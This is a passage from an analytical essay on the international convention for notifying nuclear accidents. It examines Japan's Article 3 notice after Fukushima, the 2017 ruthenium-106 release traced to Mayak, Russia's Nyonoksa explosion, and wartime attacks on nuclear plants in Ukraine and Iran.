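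The explanation is partly fair, because nobody could measure the release at the source and officials had to estimate it from readings in the surrounding area. But both estimates were about ten times the threshold, so a rough estimate would have been enough to show that level 5 was too low. The change did not affect Japan's duties under the Convention, which does not mention INES.

### A meltdown under Article 3

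Japan gave notice of the three reactor meltdowns under Article 3 of the Convention, which is voluntary, rather than under the article that makes notification compulsory. In a footnote to its June 2011 report, the IAEA records that Japan provided its information "in accordance with Article 3", and the 2015 study repeats this. The drafters had written Article 3 for accidents involving nuclear weapons.

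Japan did not invoke the companion treaty on assistance, and asked for help directly instead. This was the subject of the criticism in some newspaper reports, such as the Inquirer's *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*. That article, based on an AFP story, reported in June 2011 that Japan had never implemented the IAEA's convention on nuclear emergencies.

The footnote does not give a reason for the choice of Article 3. The accident easily met three of the four tests in Article 1. It involved a reactor, a release was likely by the first evening, and the material might cross a border. Japan's case must rest on the fourth test, radiological safety significance for another state. The nearest large foreign cities were about 1,000 kilometres away. Most of the material blew over the Pacific, and Article 1 does not cover the high seas. Doses in other countries turned out to be tiny.

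But Article 1 also covers what could happen, and on 11 March nobody knew how much would escape or where the wind would take it. In 1986, Swedish authorities had to keep cows indoors after the Chernobyl accident, even though Chernobyl is farther from Forsmark than Fukushima is from Busan. Japan therefore should probably have notified under Articles 1 and 2. A more charitable reading is that Article 3 let NISA start sending information without first deciding the difficult legal question of whether Article 1 applied.

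The choice made little difference to what the IAEA did. Article 4 requires it to pass on only what it receives under Article 2, but according to the same footnote, the IAEA runs its emergency system whether or not a state invokes the conventions. Japan had sent more than 950 messages by early June.

The legal difference was larger, because a state that reports under Article 3 has no duty to report "forthwith" or to keep supplying the data listed in Article 5. It also doesn't have to answer its neighbours' requests under Article 6, which binds only states that report under Article 2. Governments therefore could not easily accuse Japan of breaching the Convention by sending a voluntary message late. Cavoski (2013) examined Japan's international responsibility for the accident by testing its conduct against a different treaty, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety.

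### The water that Japan released on purpose

On the evening of Monday 4 April, TEPCO began pumping low-level radioactive water into the Pacific to free storage space for water in the plant's buildings that was far more radioactive. The next day, the IAEA announced in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update* (2011) that Japan had confirmed a discharge of 11,500 tonnes. The final figure was 10,393 tonnes over six days, according to Maclean's *Fukushima Daiichi water only lightly contaminated*, and the water's radioactivity was about 100 times the legal limits, depending on the sample.

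On 5 April, South Korea complained that Japan had not discussed the discharge with it beforehand, and China also criticised the lack of warning. Japan at first defended itself. Kyodo News' *Japan defends radioactive water disposal, vows to fully inform world* (2011) reports that Foreign Minister Takeaki Matsumoto said his ministry had briefed foreign diplomats in Tokyo some hours before the pumping began. Chief Cabinet Secretary Yukio Edano, the government's spokesman, said that Japan had contacted the IAEA rather than individual neighbours because the plant faces the Pacific, and that the water would not immediately contaminate neighbouring countries.

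By Wednesday, Edano had told two ministries to take more care to inform South Korea, Russia and China, according to *Japan to improve notification to foreign governments on nuke crisis* (2011). In *Japan contrite over water dump* (2011), a Korean news report, he admits that the explanation to fishermen and neighbouring countries was "insufficient", but still calls the discharge inevitable. A South Korean official said Japan had described Korea as the first country it informed after the release. This does not necessarily contradict Matsumoto, who was describing a general briefing, not a separate talk with Seoul.

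Edano's first argument was close to the Convention's own test, and by that test he was probably right. TEPCO estimated that the whole discharge contained about 150 billion becquerels. Water that leaked accidentally from Unit 2 in the same week contained around 30,000 times as much. Yet the smaller release caused the diplomatic row. The reaction was understandable, because neighbours could accept accidental leaks from a wrecked plant, but the discharge was deliberate. Japan could have phoned Seoul before the pumps started, since the plant's loss of power did not affect telephones in the offices where the decision was made.

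The Investigation Committee later acknowledged that the criticism had come from the wider international community, not only from Japan's neighbours. The dispute continued after the emergency, and in November 2019 the head of South Korea's nuclear safety agency said that Japan's reluctance to share information about releases of stored water was hampering neighbours' efforts to limit the impact, according to Reuters' *South Korea nuclear regulator wants information on radioactive Fukushima water release* (2019). Japan's routine reporting has since become much fuller. In October 2023, for example, Japan gave the IAEA (2023) its records of groundwater discharges for July and August, which the foreign ministry had also sent to every foreign mission in Japan.

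### From relaying messages to judging them

In March 2011 the IAEA authenticated messages by confirming that they came from an official contact point, and verified them by confirming that they were "clear, consistent and understood". Neither check established whether a message was true, so the false water level in Unit 1 could pass both.

Reporters and governments wanted to know what would happen next, but the IAEA's briefings did not cover this. The agency's mandate was to pass on information, co-ordinate other organisations and arrange help. It did not include forecasting an accident's course or assessing its possible consequences. Japan remained responsible for the response and for providing most of the facts. Contradicting Japan's forecast would also have been awkward for the IAEA, which relied on Japan for new data.

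The IAEA did a little more than relay information. Its four monitoring teams took their own readings in Japan from 18 March to 18 April. Its staff estimated the size of the release so that a Canadian weather centre could model where it would go, and published tables that marked the condition of each reactor in red, yellow or green. These assessments covered current conditions, but governments deciding whether to fly their citizens home needed to know what was likely to happen over the next few days.

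Member states changed the mandate in September 2011, when the IAEA's General Conference endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. Under the plan, the IAEA's staff must give governments and the public information on the potential consequences of a nuclear emergency, including "analysis of available information and prognosis of possible scenarios". In 2013 the General Conference clarified that this requirement applied to all nuclear and radiological emergencies, not only to accidents at power stations.

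The new task makes it harder for a government to hide a severe accident behind vague messages, since the IAEA can now say publicly that the evidence suggests something worse. But the IAEA's prognosis depends mostly on evidence from the state where the accident happened, and the plan gave the staff no right to demand data or enter a plant. If a government sends nothing, the IAEA has little to analyse beyond satellite pictures, weather forecasts and other countries' measurements.

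### Why nobody amended the Convention

In the months after the accident, Russia proposed amendments to the Convention and to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and the Action Plan called on the parties to consider such proposals. The parties did not amend the notification rules.

The amendment procedure is one reason the Convention has not been changed. Under Article 14, a majority of the parties must first ask for a conference, and an amendment then needs the votes of two-thirds of all parties, not just of those attending. An adopted amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a government that dislikes a stricter rule can keep the old one.

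Many officials also thought the Convention's text was not the problem. The lessons in the IAEA's 2015 study are about training, exercises and up-to-date contact lists. In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, an article on the international response, Burns (2012) argues that the accident showed a need to apply the principles of nuclear safety more carefully but exposed no gap in them. He calls the decision to work within the existing treaties modest but pragmatic.

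Governments' reluctance to accept new duties probably mattered as much. They gave more attention to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how states regulate their power stations. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 91* (2013), the IAEA's legal adviser, Peri Lynne Johnson, writes that the accident had raised questions about whether that treaty was still effective. A Swiss proposal to amend it went to a diplomatic conference in February 2015, where the parties could not agree on it and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

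Burns's argument is persuasive on safety rules but weaker on notification. With better training, NISA would have named the right plant on its first form, but that would not have settled whether Japan had a duty to send the form. In 1986 Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed that a state's emergency measures for its own people should trigger notification, which could have settled the question. Japan ordered residents within three kilometres of the plant to leave on the evening of 11 March. If the proposal had covered likely releases as well as actual ones, notification would have become compulsory less than six hours after the tsunami, regardless of the perceived danger to Busan.

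## Two disputed cases in Russia: ruthenium-106 (2017) and the Nyonoksa explosion (2019)

Russia sent no notification in two cases after the Fukushima accident. In autumn 2017, radioactive ruthenium drifted over most of Europe, and scientists in several countries traced it to the southern Urals. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, denies that an accident happened there. In August 2019, an explosion at a naval test range at Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Russia admitted that accident but told the IAEA that the Convention did not apply to it.

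Neither release is known to have caused harm outside Russia, so whether Russia had to give notice depends largely on the vaguest phrase in Article 1, "radiological safety significance".

### A detection in Milan

On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan told colleagues abroad that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air. Nobody had detected this isotope in the global atmosphere since Chernobyl. It forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split, and it loses half its activity in about a year. Hospitals use tiny amounts to treat eye tumours.

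The Milan alert went out through the Ring of Five, an informal network founded in the mid-1980s by laboratories in five northern European countries. It now covers 22 countries, and its members exchange results without going through their governments. Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, report that Czech, Austrian and Norwegian laboratories found ruthenium later the same day. Within two more days, national authorities were publishing notices.

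On 7 October the IAEA asked its 43 European member states to send their measurements and report any source they knew of. All of them sent data, and none declared an accident. Two days later the authorities of Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk, neighbouring regions in the Urals, ruled out a release on their territory.

A similar inquiry had succeeded in 1998 because the Algeciras steelworks had already called the Spanish regulator. As far as other countries could tell, no company or plant had made such a call in 2017.

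The IAEA circulated the measurements to governments in confidence on 13 October. According to Safecast, a volunteer radiation-monitoring group, the agency concluded that neither the data nor the governments' information pointed to a specific event or place. The only reading from near the Urals, taken in Yekaterinburg, showed no ruthenium. *Clarity, secrecy and fake news around ruthenium-106 measurements*, by the nuclear campaigner Haverkamp, reports that a website close to Rosatom published the measurements six days later. The IAEA would not confirm that the leaked copy was genuine, and the Dutch regulator refused to release its own copy because doing so could cause international tensions.

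The IAEA's post-Fukushima mandate to analyse the available information in an emergency might have let it say more. Instead, national institutes said publicly where the cloud had come from.

### What the filters contained

The filters held ruthenium and no other unusual radioactive substance. This ruled out a reactor accident, which would also have released iodine and caesium. The quantity ruled out a melted medical source. The French institute for radiation protection (IRSN, January 2018) estimated the release at 100 to 300 terabecquerels (trillion becquerels), and Masson and colleagues put it at about 250 terabecquerels. An eye-tumour source holds less than 10 million becquerels, so even the lowest estimate equals more than 10 million such sources. IRSN's comparison to "several thousand" sources is far too low, but the conclusion is the same.

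The remaining possible source is the processing of used reactor fuel. Plants dissolve the fuel in nitric acid, and if the solution gets hotter than about 100°C, some of the ruthenium turns into a gas, ruthenium tetroxide. IRSN says that ventilation filters catch solid particles of caesium and strontium but let this gas through, and that it turns solid again in the cooler air outside. An overheated tank can therefore release ruthenium and almost nothing else. A French plant at La Hague released a few billion becquerels of ruthenium this way in 2001.

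About 15 stations, in countries including Austria, Sweden and the Czech Republic, also found traces of ruthenium-103, which has a half-life of 39 days. Ruthenium-106 decays much more slowly, so the ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 halves about every 44 days after the fuel leaves the reactor. The filters held roughly one part of ruthenium-103 to 3,700 of ruthenium-106. Masson and colleagues calculated from this ratio that the fuel had left its reactor only 530 to 590 days earlier. Most reprocessing plants wait at least four years before processing fuel, because fresher fuel is far more radioactive and harder to handle.

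Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, then examined the stable isotopes of ruthenium on a filter from Vienna. Power station fuel stays in the reactor much longer than fuel for making weapons plutonium, so it ends up with a different mixture of isotopes. The ruthenium on the Vienna filter matched used fuel from a VVER, a Russian-designed power reactor. Four other filters from the same station, two from before the release and two from after, showed only natural ruthenium. The result rests on one contaminated filter, but it makes a military origin unlikely. The Mayak complex in the southern Urals, site of the 1957 waste explosion, routinely reprocesses fuel from one model of this reactor, the VVER-440.

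### Tracing the air back to the Urals

Masson and colleagues collected about 1,100 air measurements and 200 measurements of material deposited on the ground. The most useful came from Romania, where dozens of stations measure several times a day. They showed the cloud entering from the east on 29 September and leaving within days. Many stations detected it at once, so it must already have been about as wide as the country, some 600 kilometres, and must have started far away. This refutes the suggestion that Romania was the source because it had the highest readings.

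The researchers then used weather records to trace air back from Zimnicea, the Romanian town with the highest reading in Europe, at three-hour intervals. Two of the paths passed very close to Mayak, at a height of 500 metres or less, between the evening of 25 September and noon on the 26th.

IRSN tested a grid of 720 possible release points across Europe and western Siberia, spaced about 200 kilometres apart from north to south. For each point, it used a computer model to estimate the release that best fit 368 air measurements, then calculated the share of the model's predictions that came within a factor of two of those measurements. The share was more than 40% for points between the Volga and the Urals, about 30% at the Russian-Ukrainian border, and below 20% in western Europe. A share of 40% is good for this kind of model and is roughly what Vogt and colleagues achieved for Algeciras,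 where they already knew the location.

The method could identify a region but not a building, so evidence from the ground helped to narrow the search. The heaviest fallout measured at the time, up to 343 becquerels per square metre, was at Metlino, within 20 kilometres of Mayak. Krakow had 78. Masson and colleagues warn that such figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because monitors are always densest around a nuclear plant. One Russian sample also fits the models poorly, because it shows ruthenium falling at Kyshtym, near Mayak, on 23 or 24 September, before the release they reconstruct.

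Russian data strengthened the case. On 21 November the weather service, Roshydromet, said it had measured ruthenium in the southern Urals in late September. At the village of Argayash it recorded 986 times the usual level, according to Firstpost. Because the usual level is almost nothing, this was only 46 millibecquerels (thousandths of a becquerel) per cubic metre of air, about a quarter of the peak in Romania. As at Fribourg in 1998, the sampling period matters, because the Argayash filter ran for about five days and the Romanian one for 11 hours. If the cloud passed Argayash in a single day, the air on that day held around 230 millibecquerels per cubic metre.

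Roshydromet also described winds that carried air from the southern Urals towards the Mediterranean and then to northern Europe. Germany's radiation protection office (BfS) could not at first exclude southern Russia as the source. In *International Commission reviews release of ruthenium-106* (2018), BfS says that the Russian weather data suggested ruling out the areas west and south of the Urals.

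### The cerium order

Mayak may plausibly have been handling such fresh fuel to fill an order from physicists at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, who wanted a powerful source of cerium-144 to search for a hypothetical kind of neutrino. Mayak was the only plant able to make it. The source had to be extremely radioactive and still fit into a capsule less than 15 centimetres across, and cerium-144 loses half its activity in 285 days. Masson and colleagues calculate that using fuel cooled for two years rather than three would raise the activity per gram by more than 140%. They estimate that the release was 7 to 10% of the ruthenium-106 in the fuel the order would have needed.

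Mayak failed to deliver, and the physicists cancelled the experiment in February 2018. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) reports that the project's leaders had told colleagues in an email two months earlier that "unexpected problems occurred" during purification. Rosatom says its cerium work from August to November 2017 involved only a concentrate with barely detectable traces of ruthenium, which outsiders cannot check. The cerium explanation fits the age of the fuel, the timing and the cancellation, but the evidence for it is circumstantial, and the case for a release in the southern Urals does not depend on it.

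### Rosatom's denials and the satellite

Rosatom declared on 22 November 2017 that none of its sites had had an incident in September or October. Mayak first said that it had not extracted ruthenium for years. In December, an adviser to its director acknowledged that ruthenium-106 arises routinely when the plant processes used fuel, but insisted that its emissions were insignificant (Bellona, 2017).

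In 2019 Rosatom gave a fuller defence in World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. It said that a release of 250 terabecquerels would have raised readings at the plant to thousands of times the recorded level and set off evacuation alarms. It added that tests on 250 employees had found no excess exposure, and that the national regulator had inspected the site and found nothing.

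Russia's best argument is that such a large release from Mayak should have heavily contaminated the ground nearby, yet Russian soil surveys found little. A French campaign group, CRIIRAD, took eight soil samples in December 2017, none closer than 16 kilometres to the plant. Seven showed nothing unusual. The eighth, from the west-south-west, held an estimated 580 to 1,200 becquerels per square metre. Masson and colleagues reply that scientists know little about how ruthenium gas settles close to its source, and that so few samples could easily miss a narrow strip of fallout. The one high sample did lie in the direction the cloud took in the models. Still, the soil evidence is the weakest part of the case against Mayak, and access to the site could probably have settled the question.

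The alarm argument could also count against Rosatom. If the release came from Mayak and the instruments there could not have missed it, then the managers knew about it.

Russian officials preferred to blame a satellite that had burned up on re-entry with a ruthenium-powered battery on board. There are several good reasons to reject this:

- The UN's office for outer space affairs and Russia's own space agency knew of no such re-entry.
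- Ruthenium-106 decays too quickly to be an attractive fuel for a satellite, and the ruthenium-103 on the filters would have vanished long before the end of a normal mission.
- A satellite would have left the most ruthenium high up, but mountain stations recorded less than the valleys. Sonnblick, at 3,105 metres in the Austrian Alps, had 0.17 millibecquerels per cubic metre, while Klagenfurt, far below it, had 4.9.
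- Beryllium-7, which forms naturally at high altitude, stayed at its usual level, so no unusual amount of air had sunk from there.

### A commission without a finding

In December 2017 the nuclear safety institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, IBRAE, set up an international commission with experts from Russia, France, Germany, Finland, Sweden, Norway and the United Kingdom. The commission met in Moscow on 31 January and 11 April 2018.

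IBRAE's *Meeting of the International Independent Scientific Commission for investigation of Ru-106 case* records that, at the first meeting, the members estimated the ruthenium in the air at about 100 terabecquerels, ruled out a medical source and accepted that the isotope ratio pointed to recently used fuel. They expected no health effects. They found the uncertainties too great to reach a conclusion about the location of the release. They also noted that the Russian regulator had inspected Mayak and another site, Dimitrovgrad, and found no deviation from normal operations.

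IRSN also describes this meeting in *Detection in October 2017 of Ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2018), and says that the commission shared its hypothesis of an incident during the treatment of fuel about two years old. IBRAE's list of conclusions mentions the fuel but no incident.

Members received more Russian soil data at the second meeting but did not reach agreement. Sweden's regulator said afterwards that the data could not confirm any of the suspected activities as the source (Dalton, 2018, *Commission Has Failed To Pinpoint Source Of Ru-106 Leak, Says Sweden's SSM*). Jean-Luc Lachaume, the French member, told Physics Today that all the foreign members thought the source was probably in the Mayak region, but the Russian members disagreed.

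The European regulators' group, ENSREG, formally asked the Russian regulator about taking measurements on site. The request "did not receive a positive answer", according to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*. The Convention gives no one a right to such access, so Russia's refusal ended the investigation.

### The dose from one day's breathing

IRSN published a simple conversion for ruthenium-106. An adult who breathed air containing 1 becquerel per cubic metre for a whole year would receive 0.5 millisievert. The highest reading in Europe, at Zimnicea on 30 September, was 0.176 becquerel per cubic metre. One full day at that level gives:

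0.5 millisievert × 0.176 × (1 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.00024 millisievert

That is 0.24 microsievert (millionths of a sievert), about as much as a person receives from natural sources in an hour. This is a high estimate, because the Zimnicea reading covers only 11 hours. The cloud stayed over parts of Romania for up to three days, but even three days at the peak would have added less than 1 microsievert.

Food added little to the dose. Plants take up ruthenium poorly, and according to IRSN, up to 99% of what they absorb stays in their roots. The IAEA's criterion for traded food, 1 millisievert a year, is more than 4,000 times the dose from that day in Zimnicea.

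### Did the release meet the threshold?

If the ruthenium came from Mayak, the case easily meets the first three tests in Article 1, because the plant is a nuclear fuel cycle facility, a release occurred, and the material reached 31 European countries.

The release fails the fourth test if judged by its actual effect abroad, because no government had reason to take protective measures and none did.

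But Article 1 covers releases that "could" matter to another state, so the fairer question is what people at the plant could have foreseen. IRSN's *Detection of ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2017) estimated that an accident of this size in France would have required protective measures for people within a few kilometres. France's nuclear regulator, ASN, thought that food could exceed the legal limits within a few tens of kilometres. Mayak is roughly 200 kilometres from Kazakhstan. A forecast based on the amount actually released would therefore have shown a serious local accident and no significant effect across the border.

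In the first hours, though, nobody could have known how much would escape. If the cerium explanation is right, the fuel solution held 10 to 14 times as much ruthenium as escaped. If most of it had escaped while the wind was blowing south, food in northern Kazakhstan might have exceeded the limits too. On that view, the release met the threshold while it was under way, and Russia should have notified at once and sent a reassuring correction later. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because it assumes that the staff noticed the leak and that more could have escaped. Australia's 1986 presumption in favour of notifying would have easily settled the question. The trigger that Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed that year would not have applied, because it depended on domestic emergency measures and Russia took none.

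Other countries would have welcomed a notification even if the law did not require one. Their laboratories spent weeks searching for the source, while rumours spread that the release came from Romania or from an exploding ammunition depot in Ukraine. Lachaume thought the event probably deserved level 4 or 5 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. Georg Steinhauser, who co-led the 2019 study, called it probably the largest single release from a civilian reprocessing plant. The event has no official rating because a country must first report an event as its own.

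### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On the morning of 8 August 2019, an explosion occurred on a platform in the White Sea, about 4 kilometres from the test range at Nyonoksa. Severodvinsk, a city of 190,000 people, lies 25 kilometres to the east. Most of the entries below come from Krzyzaniak's (2019) chronology, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, of the official statements that followed.

| August 2019 | Who | Statement |
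|---|---|---|
| 8 | Defence ministry | A liquid-fuelled jet engine exploded during a test, and radiation is normal |
| 8 | Severodvinsk city government | Two meters registered a short rise in radiation (the city removed this notice the same evening) |
| 10 | Rosatom | Five employees died in a test involving "isotopic sources of fuel" |
| 13 | Weather service | Radiation in Severodvinsk rose briefly, by up to 16 times |
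| 19 | President Putin | There is no threat and no increase in radiation |
| 21 | Kremlin spokesman | The test involved a nuclear-propelled missile |
| 26 | Weather service | The explosion released four radioactive isotopes |

The last entry matters most because it helps distinguish a reactor from an isotope source, the device Rosatom's wording suggested. An isotope source is a kind of battery that runs on heat from a slowly decaying material, while a reactor splits atoms in a chain reaction. The University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* lists the four isotopes as strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140. Barium-139 loses half its activity in less than an hour and a half, so it must have formed that day, which means that atoms were splitting. According to the Vienna page, it is unclear why only these four were detected.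 A likely reason is that all four are decay products of krypton and xenon, the gases that escape most easily from damaged fuel.

The United States had separately reached the same conclusion. On 10 October a State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told a UN committee that the explosion was "the result of a nuclear reaction". *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion* (Bugos, 2019) reports that DiNanno said it happened while a Russian crew was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which had been on the seabed since a failed test early in 2018. The missile is the Burevestnik, which NATO calls Skyfall. DiNanno later said that the radiation cloud "was not dangerous per se" and that Washington objected to the cover-up. Washington had a motive to embarrass Moscow, but the Kremlin had already confirmed the type of missile, and the isotopes independently support his claim of a nuclear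 reaction.

DiNanno's remark about the cloud is right for the city. Russia's envoy in Vienna said in TASS's *August 8 accident near Severodvinsk had nothing to do with nuclear tests* (2019) that radiation in Severodvinsk peaked at 1.78 microsieverts an hour and returned to normal within about two hours. Even two hours at the peak would give a person less than a day's dose of natural radiation. People closer to the platform were in much more danger, and Webb's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (2019) reports that one doctor who had dealt with the casualties later tested positive for caesium-137.

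### The stations that stopped sending

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear explosions. Russia hosts seven of the stations that monitor airborne radioactive particles. The two nearest to the accident, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on 10 August. Three more, at Zalesovo, Bilibino and Peleduy, had stopped by 13 August. Russian operators blamed "communication and network issues".

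The timing is suspicious. The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, published a simulation, summarised on the University of Vienna page, in which the cloud reached Dubna on 10 August, Kirov on the 11th and Zalesovo on the 13th. Readings from these places would have shown every member of the CTBTO what the missile contained. But nobody has proved that Russia switched the stations off. The silent stations included Bilibino and Peleduy, which lie thousands of kilometres to the east. Those two came back by 20 August and began sending the missing data, and Zerbo publicly thanked the Russian operators for their co-operation.

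Russia could legally turn off its monitoring stations. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sending the data was "entirely voluntary for any country" and that the accident was no concern of the CTBTO (Osborn and Kiselyova, 2019, *Russia to nuclear test ban monitor*). A CTBTO spokesperson agreed that sending the data was voluntary, because the test-ban treaty has not entered into force (Finnegan, 2019, *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*).

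In 1986 and 2017, foreign measurements exposed releases that the responsible governments did not report, but the instruments nearest to Nyonoksa were in Russia. After the explosion there, Norway's radiation authority increased its sampling and found a trace of radioactive iodine near the Russian border. It finds such traces six to eight times a year and could not link this one to the explosion.

### Russia's case that it owed no notice

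The IAEA contacted Russia, and the Russian emergencies ministry replied that the Convention did not apply. Webb quotes its two reasons, that the site was not a facility for the peaceful use of nuclear energy and that radiation in the region had returned to its natural level.

The first reason is wrong, because Article 1 of the Convention covers military reactors as well as civil ones. The article's list includes the accident if the missile carried a reactor, as the isotopes indicate, but not if it carried an isotope battery, since such batteries are covered only in space objects. Rosatom's description of the device was therefore also the best one for Russia's legal position.

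Russia might answer that a nuclear-powered missile is a nuclear weapon, and that the drafters deliberately left weapons out. This is a better argument, but not a strong one, because the drafters left out accidents with warheads. A missile's engine is closer to a warship's reactor, which the Convention covers even though the ship is a weapon of war.

The second reason is better. The duty to notify depends on what might cross a border, so the fact that radiation soon returned to normal doesn't matter in itself. But the release was small, and the nearest foreign territory, in Finland, was about 400 kilometres away.

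| Test in Article 1 | Ruthenium, 2017 | Nyonoksa, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed facility or activity | Yes, if the source was Mayak | Yes, if the missile had a reactor |
| Release occurs or is likely | Yes | Yes |
| Has crossed a border or may do so | Yes | Possibly, but no foreign station confirmed it |
| Could be of radiological safety significance for another State | Not in the event, but arguably while it was under way | Almost certainly not |

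Russia therefore probably had no duty to notify anyone of the Nyonoksa explosion, though mainly for the second of the reasons it gave. Russia took over the Soviet Union's place in the Convention, but the Soviet promise of 1986 to report accidents outside Article 1 was political, and it also depended on a risk across the border. A voluntary notice under Article 3 would have suited the case well, because a message on 8 August giving the time, the place and the words "nuclear-powered device" would have met the article's purpose without describing the engine.

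Norway has tried to close the gap through an agreement with Russia, in which the two countries undertake to tell each other of accidents that could spread contamination across their border. Barents Observer's *Norway, Russia sign deal on nuclear accidents* reports that their civilian nuclear bodies signed joint procedures for doing so. According to The Moscow Times (2022), Russia has never used the arrangement for an accident with a military reactor, even after a deadly fire on the nuclear-powered submarine *Losharik* off the Kola Peninsula in July 2019, five weeks before Nyonoksa.

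## Nuclear plants under attack: Ukraine and Iran since 2022

On 4 March 2022 Russian troops seized the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in south-eastern Ukraine, Europe's largest nuclear power station. Rosatom has claimed to run the plant since October 2022, and it is still on the front line. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, and further strikes followed in 2026.

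The Convention's drafters had in mind a government reluctant to report an accident on its own territory. At Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine owns the plant, Russia controls it, and each accuses the other of endangering it. So far no attack in Ukraine or Iran is known to have released enough radioactive material to affect safety abroad, and other states have usually learned of radiation levels within hours.

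### Is an armed attack an accident?

Because the Convention does not define "accident", one can reasonably argue that it does not cover attacks. The IAEA's safety glossary defines an accident as an unintended event, and an attack on a reactor is deliberate. The agency also treats accidents as a matter of nuclear safety and deliberate acts as a matter of nuclear security, a distinction that the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2023) sets out on its first page.

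Novotná and Handrlica, two lawyers from Slovakia and the Czech Republic, take the opposite view in *Playing with Fire at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*. They argue that the Convention does not distinguish between accidents in peacetime and accidents in war, so a release after a military attack "undeniably" falls under it. They also discuss the 1963 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, which frees a plant's operator from liability if the damage is directly due to armed conflict. This strengthens their case, because the drafters of the 1986 Convention could have copied that exception and did not.

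The glossary's definition is also wrong to depend on the attacker's intent. The duty to warn falls on the state responsible for the reactor, and that state did not intend the shelling. Australia's expert made the same point about sabotage during the drafting. The wider reading of "accident" is therefore better, and it still applies in wartime because treaties do not lapse automatically when fighting starts.

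An attack must also meet the other conditions in Article 1, and most have not come close to doing so. The last working reactor at Zaporizhzhia shut down on 11 September 2022, and its fuel now gives off far less heat than the fuel at Fukushima did on the first day. When the plant lost outside power in November 2026, the staff switched off all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors and cooled only two of the spent fuel pools. The water warmed slowly, and the staff planned to run the pumps periodically. A release was not "likely" in those conditions, so Article 1 did not require anyone to report them. Most of the messages governments have sent during these wars were voluntary.

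### One plant, two governments

Article 1 covers facilities that belong to a state or to people and companies under its "jurisdiction or control". In peacetime the same government has both, but at the Zaporizhzhia plant they are split between Ukraine and Russia. The UN General Assembly declared in October 2022 that Russia's annexation of the region had no validity, and the IAEA still regards the plant as Ukrainian. But Russian troops guard it, and a Russian state company manages it.

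Novotná and Handrlica conclude that Russia would be primarily responsible for giving notice, because the Convention puts the duty on the state that can find out what has happened, and Ukraine cannot. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, which South Africa was occupying unlawfully, the International Court of Justice similarly held that a state's responsibility for acts that affect other states rests on physical control of territory, whether or not its title is valid.

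A simpler argument for Russia's duty to notify is that the company that claims to run the plant has its seat in Moscow, so it is a legal entity under Russian jurisdiction wherever it works. Other governments can use this argument to hold Russia to the duty without conceding anything about who owns the land.

Novotná and Handrlica think it would be inappropriate to place the duty primarily on Ukraine. That seems right, but Ukraine probably keeps a smaller duty alongside Russia's, because it still has jurisdiction. It could meet this duty by passing on whatever it learns from satellites or from monitors on its own side of the river. Receiving warnings from both governments would not harm neighbouring states.

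The occupation also weakens the agreements that neighbours made with each other under Article 9. In 1998 Ukraine agreed to notify Slovakia directly of any nuclear accident on Ukrainian territory. Novotná and Handrlica argue that Ukraine cannot be held to this for a plant it does not control, and that the state in control must instead give notice under the Convention. Slovakia would then depend on Russia, which never signed the 1998 agreement, and on the IAEA in Vienna to pass on the notification.

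The Convention's terms "facilities" and "activities" do not cover a state that attacks another state's nuclear plant. Israel and the United States are both parties, but the Iranian plants were not theirs, and Article 1 does not list bombing as an activity. Only Iran could have owed notice of a release from Natanz or Fordow.

### What Kyiv and Moscow told Vienna

Ukraine used the Convention's channel from the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion. On 24 February 2022 its nuclear regulator, acting as competent authority under the Convention, notified the IAEA's emergency centre of martial law and an alert at Chernobyl, which Russian troops had taken over. There had been no radioactive release, and martial law is not a nuclear event.

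The next day the regulator reported that radiation at Chernobyl had risen to as much as 9.46 microsieverts an hour, which it attributed to heavy military vehicles stirring up soil that was already contaminated. The IAEA judged the level low and within the range it had seen in the zone before. On 4 March Ukraine reported that a projectile had set fire to a training building at Zaporizhzhia, a few hundred metres from the reactors, and that radiation there had not changed.

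In a letter dated 1 March 2022, Russia's mission in Vienna told the IAEA that Russian forces controlled the area around the Zaporizhzhia plant, that staff were working normally and that radiation levels were normal. Since then, Moscow's reports have mostly accused Ukraine of drone attacks and shelling. Russia claims the plant as its own, so it does not accept that it owes notice as an occupier.

Ukraine wanted to inform the world but was losing its sources of information, and Russia, which now had them, was in no hurry to share. The link that carried Chernobyl's radiation readings to the IAEA failed on 24 February and came back only on 6 June, two months after the Russians had left. At Zaporizhzhia, shelling damaged monitoring equipment, and by August 2022 the staff had only limited access to their own emergency centre and very little contact with the regulator in Kyiv. Russian specialists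 were demanding daily reports from the plant's managers on everything from maintenance to nuclear fuel, according to Ukrainian statements in Nuclear Engineering International.

### IAEA staff as witnesses

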